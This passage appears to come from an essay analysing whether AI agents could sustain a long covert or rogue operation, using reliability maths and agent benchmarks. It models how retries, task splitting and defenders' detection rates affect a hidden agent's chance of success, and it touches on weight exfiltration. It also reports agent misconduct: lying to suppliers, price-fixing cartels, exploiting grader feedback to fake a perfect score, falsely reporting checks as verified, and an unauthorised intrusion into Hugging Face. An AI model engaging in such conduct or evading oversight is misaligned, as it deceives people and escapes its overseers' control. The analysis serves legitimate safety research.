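Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

The same model shows how many steps the agent can take before its chance of success falls to some level *s*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula:

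*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

When errors are rare, ln *p* is almost exactly minus the error rate. The number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the length of task the agent can do at that success rate.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
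|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task models can complete grows exponentially.

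The compounding-error model explains how an agent can be good at every step of a long operation and still be very unlikely to complete it. But it also implies that a small improvement in reliability at each step could remove much of this weakness, which is a problem for any argument that relies on agents being unreliable.

Small improvements in reliability can still require far more computing power. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the usual scaling laws that halving the error rate through more training alone would take roughly 90 times as much. METR's horizons have recently doubled every 129 days, and computing power has not grown nearly 90-fold in that time. If the simple model is even roughly right, most of the gain must have come from better methods, probably including some that help agents recover from errors.

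The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue that language models have no future. In a slide for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let *e* be the probability that a given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, a problem he called "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

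Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The third assumption is clearly false for current agents. AISI found that an agent needs billions of tokens for a task that takes a person a week. To succeed half the time over a billion tokens, a model that couldn't recover would have to make fewer than one error per billion tokens. Models make mistakes far more often than that, so they must recover from nearly all of them. The formula can still be useful if we count only unrecovered errors, but then we can't measure the error rate by looking at single tokens.

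### A half-life for AI agents

It is hard to say what counts as one step of a real task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by using METR's measure, the time a human would need. He proposed that agents have a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next moment of a task if it has not failed so far. If this rate is constant, an agent that has completed nine hours of human work is as likely to fail in the tenth hour as it was in the first.

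Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord describes each agent by a half-life, the task length at which success falls to one half. This is the same as METR's 50% horizon. If *h* is the half-life and *t* the length of the task, the chance of success is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success depends only on the total length, so it is the same whether we treat an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute pieces.

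For an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about the horizon METR gave GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

So an agent that can do a week's work half the time may reach a 99% success rate only on jobs of about half an hour. This supports METR's belief that a rogue agent would need to be much more reliable than a 50% horizon shows.

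Ord's model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prediction is much further off for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, although occasional failures on easy tasks probably distorted that ratio.

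The constant hazard rate model also never fitted people's results. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model therefore predicts a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but Ord noticed that they succeeded more than 20% of the time. One explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that METR's graph combined people of different ability, and the most able still succeeded at lengths where the others no longer did.

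### Does the hazard rate fall?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data that used Weibull curves. A Weibull curve lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on, and it adds one number, the shape *k*, to Ord's formula:

(1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The models' *k* hardly changed as they improved. Better models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but the rate did not fall any faster.

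The table compares two agents with the same 50% horizon of 40 hours:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 93% |
| 10 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 520 hours (about three months' work) | 0.01% | 4% |

The agent with the falling hazard rate is less dependable on short tasks. Its 80% and 99% horizons are 6 hours and 2 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 35 minutes for the other agent. But it does much better on very long tasks, with about a 1 in 25 chance of success at three months, compared with 1 in 8,000. If a developer ran a thousand copies, a defender of the safety argument could perhaps dismiss a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, but not 1 in 25.

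Neither three-month figure is a reliable forecast, because METR's data contained no task longer than 30 hours. The curves also disagree about very short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, though he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data.

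A more basic problem is that these curves can show a falling hazard rate even when the agent's hazard rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard tasks, where it has a 50% chance of getting through each hour, and easy tasks, where it has a 90% chance. On average, it succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If we treat these averages as one curve, the agent seems to have a 30% chance of failing in the first hour, 24% in the second if it gets that far, and 19% in the third. The hazard rate only seems to fall because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

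Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that horizon curves can't settle the question, even with more data of the same kind. Whenever METR's curve has a slope of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks on which the hazard rate rises.

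The predicted average success rate for tasks of a given length, say 20% for 160-hour tasks, is the same whether the hazard rate falls during each task or tasks simply differ in difficulty. But the explanation matters when judging an agent partway through an operation. An agent that has survived its first month in hiding is probably becoming less likely to fail if the hazard rate really falls, whereas if tasks simply differ, its survival shows that this operation was one of the easier ones.

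Zhao tried to separate the two explanations using METR's repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant, completing a two-hour task twice is as hard as completing a similar four-hour task once, since both require four hours without a failure. If the rate falls during a task, the four-hour task is easier, because failure is less likely in its second half than in its first, and if the rate rises, the four-hour task is harder.

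Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, which included o3 and GPT-5, two successes on the same task were more common than one success on a task twice as long. This points to a rising hazard rate. The evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 was weaker. Three of five strong models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, and none of ten models did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

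These results depend on assumptions that Zhao could not check, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. A rising hazard rate could mean that agents get less reliable as they work, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for AI. To tell these apart, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and see how often agents had gone wrong by each point.

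### When models see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues had already followed models through a single, very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan anything, so any mistake was in carrying out the instructions.

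Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of still being right fall below 50% within 15 turns. The models also became less accurate on each turn as the task went on, whereas the simple compounding model assumes that accuracy per turn stays constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Making the models larger didn't fix this. Very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors.

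Self-conditioning, in which an early mistake increases the chance of later ones, disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that had learned to reason in writing before answering, Sinha and colleagues found. These models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers now use reasoning models for most agents, so self-conditioning in its original form is probably not what holds the best agents back. This weakens one reason for reassurance about long operations, because self-conditioning would make the hazard rate rise and could cause even a good agent to fail after one slip.

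Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words to add up, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could handle no more than six at 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. By the simple formula, GPT-5 was about 99.99% reliable per step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 handle five times as many words.

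Because adding up numbers is unlike most work, Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent trying to shop online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent can also get stuck like this because it has misjudged its situation, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix.

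### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that repairs some of its mistakes has a lower effective error rate. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and its half-life becomes ten times as long.

If the agent can always get back on track eventually, errors need not compound. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an agent that is off track has some chance of returning at each step. Suppose it goes off track on 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of returning at each later step. Over any long task, it will be on track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time. Under the simple model, it would have almost no chance of staying on track for 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes a way to test which model fits better when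 a program checks the agent's work, but reports no results.

Agents seem to repair their own mistakes better when something outside the model shows that they are wrong. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that check their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to recheck their running totals. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checking used up the space they had for text. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

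*The Horizon Gap* also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-checking is especially bad at finding. If so, better models could be worse at repairing the errors they still make. But the survey also finds that success on long tasks depends less on the model and increasingly on the scaffold, which can run tests, catch failures and have the agent try again.

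Two papers from October 2026 report some progress in correcting agents' errors. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that a method called Self-Direction repaired 28 mistakes on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and raised the score by 17 percentage points, which was better than rerunning the model. *ReflectPO* (2026) trained agents to find and correct their own errors during long tasks. It found that they could do so "to some extent", but calls the general problem an open challenge.

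For a dangerous operation, the most important question is which mistakes an agent can repair. It can copy a damaged file again, but it can't undo alerting an investigator. The technical parts of an operation might therefore follow Miranda's model more closely, and the parts that must stay hidden might follow the simple model more closely. In that case, the number of times the agent risks detection would matter much more than the total length of the operation.

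### A million steps without an error

Scaffolds can also prevent mistakes by having several copies of a model vote before acting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and models working alone usually go wrong within a few hundred.

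Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move separately, giving the model only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to reply with the next move and the new position. They repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They also threw away replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

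The mathematics shows why a few votes are enough. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the model is right with probability *p* and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose that a model is right 99.9% of the time, which is about the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues report for short replies. These are its chances of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly:

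| Lead required | Chance of an error on each move | Chance of no errors at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead reduces the error rate a thousandfold, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task with ten times as many steps therefore takes a little more than ten times as much computation.

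This is a serious problem for premise 3. A tester who ran GPT-4.1-mini alone would conclude that it can't follow a plan for more than a few hundred steps, but somebody with a different scaffold could make the same model follow one for a million.

But Meyerson and colleagues gave their system the strategy, so they tested only its ability to follow a plan, which they call execution, and not its ability to come up with one, which they call insight. Voting also requires steps small enough that the model gets each one right more often than it gives any particular wrong answer. This is easy to arrange for a move in a puzzle but much harder for a question such as whether a cloud provider has become suspicious, because it may not be possible to answer that in small steps.

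Voting also helps only if the copies make different mistakes. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini never made an error on the same move twice, but one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. If a model gets a step wrong most of the time, voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only slightly on their adding task, so the success with the Towers of Hanoi may not carry over even to other simple tasks.

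### Splitting a task up

Meyerson and colleagues split their task into the smallest possible pieces. Cotra's argument against premise 1 also relies on splitting tasks, though into much larger pieces. Splitting a task doesn't by itself reduce compounding. If an agent has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 40 hours, and a 40-hour task is divided into eight five-hour pieces, the agent has about a 92% chance of completing each piece. Its chance of completing all eight is 0.92^8, or about 50%, the same as its chance on the undivided task.

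The benefit comes from checking each piece before starting the next. Suppose a check catches every failed piece and a second agent gets one chance to redo it. If the two attempts are independent, both fail only 0.7% of the time, so the chance of completing all eight pieces is about 95%. Repeating the whole task once would raise the chance only to 75% and take more work.

*On economics of A S I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that splitting a task among fresh agents is worse than having a single agent retry. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, each fresh agent starts again at the point where the rate is highest. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task would have an 82% chance of completing a five-hour piece, but the chance of eight fresh agents completing all eight pieces would be 20%.

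With a check and one retry for each piece, though, the chance of success recovers to 77%, slightly better than the 75% from repeating the whole task. The objection also depends on the hazard rate falling within a task, and Zhao showed that the curves can't establish this. If tasks only differ in difficulty, a fresh agent has no such disadvantage.

Whether splitting a task works therefore depends on how well the agents can check each piece. They can check software by running tests, but with a plan to deceive a bank, they would have to judge the quality of each piece themselves, which current agents do less well. Someone also has to divide the task correctly, and a mistake there would affect every piece.

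### Trying again

An agent may also try a whole operation many times and need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour operation 6% of the time if its hazard rate were constant, and ten attempts would give it about a 48% chance of at least one success. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, those figures rise to 20% and about 90%. If these estimates are right, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an agent that can try repeatedly.

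Estimates of the chance that at least one of ten copies of a model will succeed are probably too high if they treat the attempts as independent. The copies share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to fail for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran a model several times on one task, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with METR's fitted success rates, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

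GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always passed another third, and we can correct the arithmetic for this in two ways. One is to assume that it could never do the tasks it always failed. The other is to assume that success rates vary continuously from task to task, with most of them close to 0% or 100%. A beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.25 describes this, and it reproduces GPT-5's pattern of thirds quite well over six runs. Starting from a 50% chance on one attempt, the three assumptions give:

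| Attempts at the same task | Independent | A third of tasks impossible | Continuous variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 72% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 67% | 85% |

Most of the benefit of retrying disappears after a few attempts. But six failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible. If success rates instead vary continuously across tasks, an agent that can try 100 times gets past about half of the tasks on which it first failed six times. METR's data can't show which assumption is better, because METR doesn't run each task 100 times. An agent that varies its method or can call on a different model would also do better than identical copies.

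The independent column is more accurate for an agent that tries ten different servers. The correction matters more when every copy has to get through the same bottleneck, such as getting the model's weights out of its developer's network.

Both calculations treat failure as free. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of exposing the agent and ending the whole campaign, and that the agent otherwise keeps trying. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

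*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

For independent attempts on the 160-hour operation, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Agent succeeds on 6% of attempts | Agent succeeds on 20% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 12% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% | 20% |

Better detection affects the weaker agent's chance of success more than a large difference in ability does. If defenders notice half of its failures instead of a tenth, its chance of success falls from 40% to 12%, which is lower than the stronger agent's chance when defenders notice every failure. METR's time horizons don't measure how often people would notice an agent's failures.

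## What agents do when left running for hours or days

Researchers can test an agent's coherence by letting the agent run for hours or days and watching what it does. Time horizons don't measure coherence directly.

### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. Every decision was easy on its own. A typical run used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours, covering weeks or months of simulated time.

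The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who spent five hours on the task. But it made a profit in only three of its five runs. In the shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock the machine and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

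Memory limits don't clearly explain the breakdowns. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when this memory filled up. The agent could also keep notes, though Sonnet never reread the long summaries it wrote every day.

Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Better models and tools later made the shop profitable, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. In a similar trial at a newspaper's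 offices, a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that this shop also failed, after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Newer models do much better in the simulation, which has also become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the current version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who work against the agent. In a competitive version run in 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed rival machines on the same street. Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

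Recent reports on this test describe misconduct more than confusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. This is some evidence that agents are getting better at dealing with adversaries, which METR considered a weakness of theirs in early 2026. However, the suppliers and competitors were simulated, and real ones may be harder to fool.

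*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each agent run 20 simulated vending machines on its own for 180 days. The agent chose from 1,372 products, ordered them days in advance and paid for every visit to a machine. The study compared the agents with a simple program that follows textbook rules for managing stock. The agents and the program each started with 40,000 yuan.

| | Average final assets (yuan) |
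|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

All 15 runs made money, so no agent ruined its business as some did in 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the rules, and it did so in all three of its runs. The test left out the strongest models of the time, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is better evidence about typical agents than about the best ones.

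Most agents didn't seem to get better at the job. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changing conditions may explain part of this. Some agents repeated mistakes. In one run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, including 80 more units of a product when it already had over 2,000 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash once made four requests for four units of a product with only three units left, then corrected itself. Five days later it made the same four requests and the same correction.

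A rogue agent would have to pay for its own computing power, so the profits matter too. GPT-6.1 Sol added 1,117 yuan to its assets for every dollar spent running the model. That return would be alarming in a real business, but Shi and colleagues had to assume the profit margins, and the agent started with money and a network of machines. It also didn't have to hide what it was.

### Stopping early

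Agents often fail at long tasks because they stop too soon. Kwa and colleagues found this to be the most common cause when they read failed runs by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether newer agents can work for as long as they are asked to. The study gave agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, running each task three times with a different requested duration. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and agents could stop early.

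| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Finished earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Finished later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work for the longest time tested on each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested time. This is often sensible, such as when it is asked to spend 20 minutes on a question that takes 20 seconds. On open-ended tasks, where more work can usually improve the result, asking Fable to work 16 times as long made it run about eight times as long. But stopping early sometimes lowered its score. On one computer-use task, it scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to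 work for an hour.

GPT-6 Astra was much more punctual, but it didn't always use the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 49 of its punctual runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then paused until the time was up.

These results are weak evidence about runs lasting days, because only four of the tasks had requested run times longer than 8.3 hours. But they suggest that stopping early is more a habit than a limit on ability. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the two models' scaffolds, so it probably comes from how their developers trained them. A scaffold can also prompt an agent to continue after it stops.

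### Twelve hours and more

The scaffold used in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, does this automatically and also restarts agents after crashes. The benchmark's 134 tasks, in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics, take experts an average of 57 hours each. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit its work repeatedly to get a score or other feedback.

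The table shows the average scores of the two best models that the researchers tested, out of 100:

| Hours of work | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 |

These averages closely follow an S-shaped curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the score after *t* hours, *S*max is the ceiling the score approaches, *t*mid is the time to reach half that ceiling, and *β* is the steepness. METR's curve has the same form, but it falls as tasks get longer, while this one rises as the agent keeps working. The formula also fitted 72-hour runs by two models on 18 of the tasks.

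The score at each point is the agent's best so far, so it can't fall. An agent that repeated itself for the last ten hours of a twelve-hour run would keep the score it had after two hours. These results therefore may not show that agents can make steady, though slowing, progress for three days.

In a separate, more informative experiment, researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 work on each of 17 tasks for 12 hours, either in one continuous run or in six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six fresh attempts averaged 36.1. If the agent had lost track of its work after a few hours, the fresh attempts should have scored at least as well. This is the clearest evidence that agents can build on their own work for much of a day.

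Opus 4.8 scored higher when it could see up to a million tokens of its history than when it could see only 200,000. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, so the shorter memory lowered scores throughout the run, but the effect didn't grow over time.

Frequent feedback probably explains much of this success. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours. Only 27 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but the others had no penalty beyond the time they took. The agent found the weakest part of its analysis, concentrated on that, and kept the parts that already worked, which raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0.

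Frequent feedback also makes cheating easier. During the benchmark's development, an agent made more than 400 submissions to a fluid-dynamics task and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. It got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such exploits.

People may still make better use of long periods than agents do. *EdgeBench* cites a study of a long coding contest in which agents reached a plateau while strong human contestants kept improving. But the gap may be closing quickly. On 18 tasks where models start from similar scores, the improvement they made in two hours grew about eightfold between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

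### Why mistakes survive

*The Horizon Gap* names three typical failures in long runs: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting from the goal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mistakes behind such failures.

In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

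Wang and colleagues then traced 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, back to the first mistake that led to the failure. This typically happened 18% of the way through. In 42% of the runs it was a bad decision that the agents had enough information to avoid, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check. The failures showed up in several ways, often more than one in the same run:

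| What went wrong | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Agents didn't check the result, or checked only part of it | 44 |
| Agents checked the result and wrongly approved it | 44 |
| Agents repeated steps | 33 |
| Agents stopped too early | 22 |
| Agents drifted from the task | 15 |

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

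An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem returned. GLM-5.3-Flash may have done something similar when it corrected its restocking requests and then repeated them.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to current agents in general. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so they left out every run in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered. Most of the runs were also short, often no more than a few dozen steps, and came from collections published in 2025. A language model assigned the labels, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people would agree with them. In 88 runs where a person had marked the decisive step, the model's choice was within one step of it 59% of the time.

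Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have caught each mistake. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the mistakes, and a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught 67%. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because the mistake was usually in the plan or the instructions and the agents would have repeated it.

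Nobody has rerun these tasks with the safeguards in place, so the percentages are informed guesses. But people could build such safeguards into a scaffold, which is a problem for premise 3. The judge would have to be independent, though, and adding another agent isn't always enough, as the newspaper's shop showed.

Some of the failures had causes outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have underestimated the agents.

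### Projects that took days

Agents also contributed to two very large projects in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days. A person translating 1,000 lines a day would need about two years of working days.

One engineer supervised Claude throughout, so it did not work alone for the 11 days. Progress was also unusually easy to check, because the old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, and any difference in behaviour was probably a mistake. Much of a translation can also be done piece by piece, so no single agent has to keep track of the whole project. The project is therefore strong evidence that one person and many hours of agent work can complete a huge task, but weaker evidence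 that an agent could plan one.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. No agent had to run for more than four days, but the group had to keep making progress on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

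It is unclear how much people steered this work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the main idea and the agents did the enormous job of making it work. On OpenAI's account, the agents may also have found the strategy, which would be much stronger evidence that they can direct a long project.

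A computer can check every step of such a proof, so the agents could find out whether an argument was valid without asking a person. It is harder to tell whether a valid step is useful, since a correct result may not help complete the proof. The agents must have handled this well enough to finish, perhaps partly by trying many approaches at once.

### What is left of the claim

AI agents can now sustain coherent action for several days in technical work if they get frequent, reliable feedback and something restarts them when they stop. Saved files, other agents and a supervising engineer can all help keep a project on track, so the coherence doesn't have to come from one agent's memory.

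Most agents still seem bad at noticing when a long plan has gone wrong if the feedback is slow or easy to misread. They may fix the immediate problem but keep the assumption that caused it. An agent that had to stay hidden for months would often get this kind of feedback. Ordering a thousand extra units for a warehouse only wastes money, but repeatedly using a server that investigators are watching could end the operation.

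This weakness is less certain for the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol ran a simulated business well for six months, and much of the evidence against agents comes from older or cheaper models. None of the tests described here ran the strongest models unsupervised for weeks while people tried to stop them. A defender of premise 2 can point to the mistakes agents still make in easier conditions, but has to infer that agents would fail in harder ones.

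## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the argument

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. It was an accident, but it is the closest thing so far to a trial of agents working unsupervised against real defenders. OpenAI published its own account and let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

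### What happened

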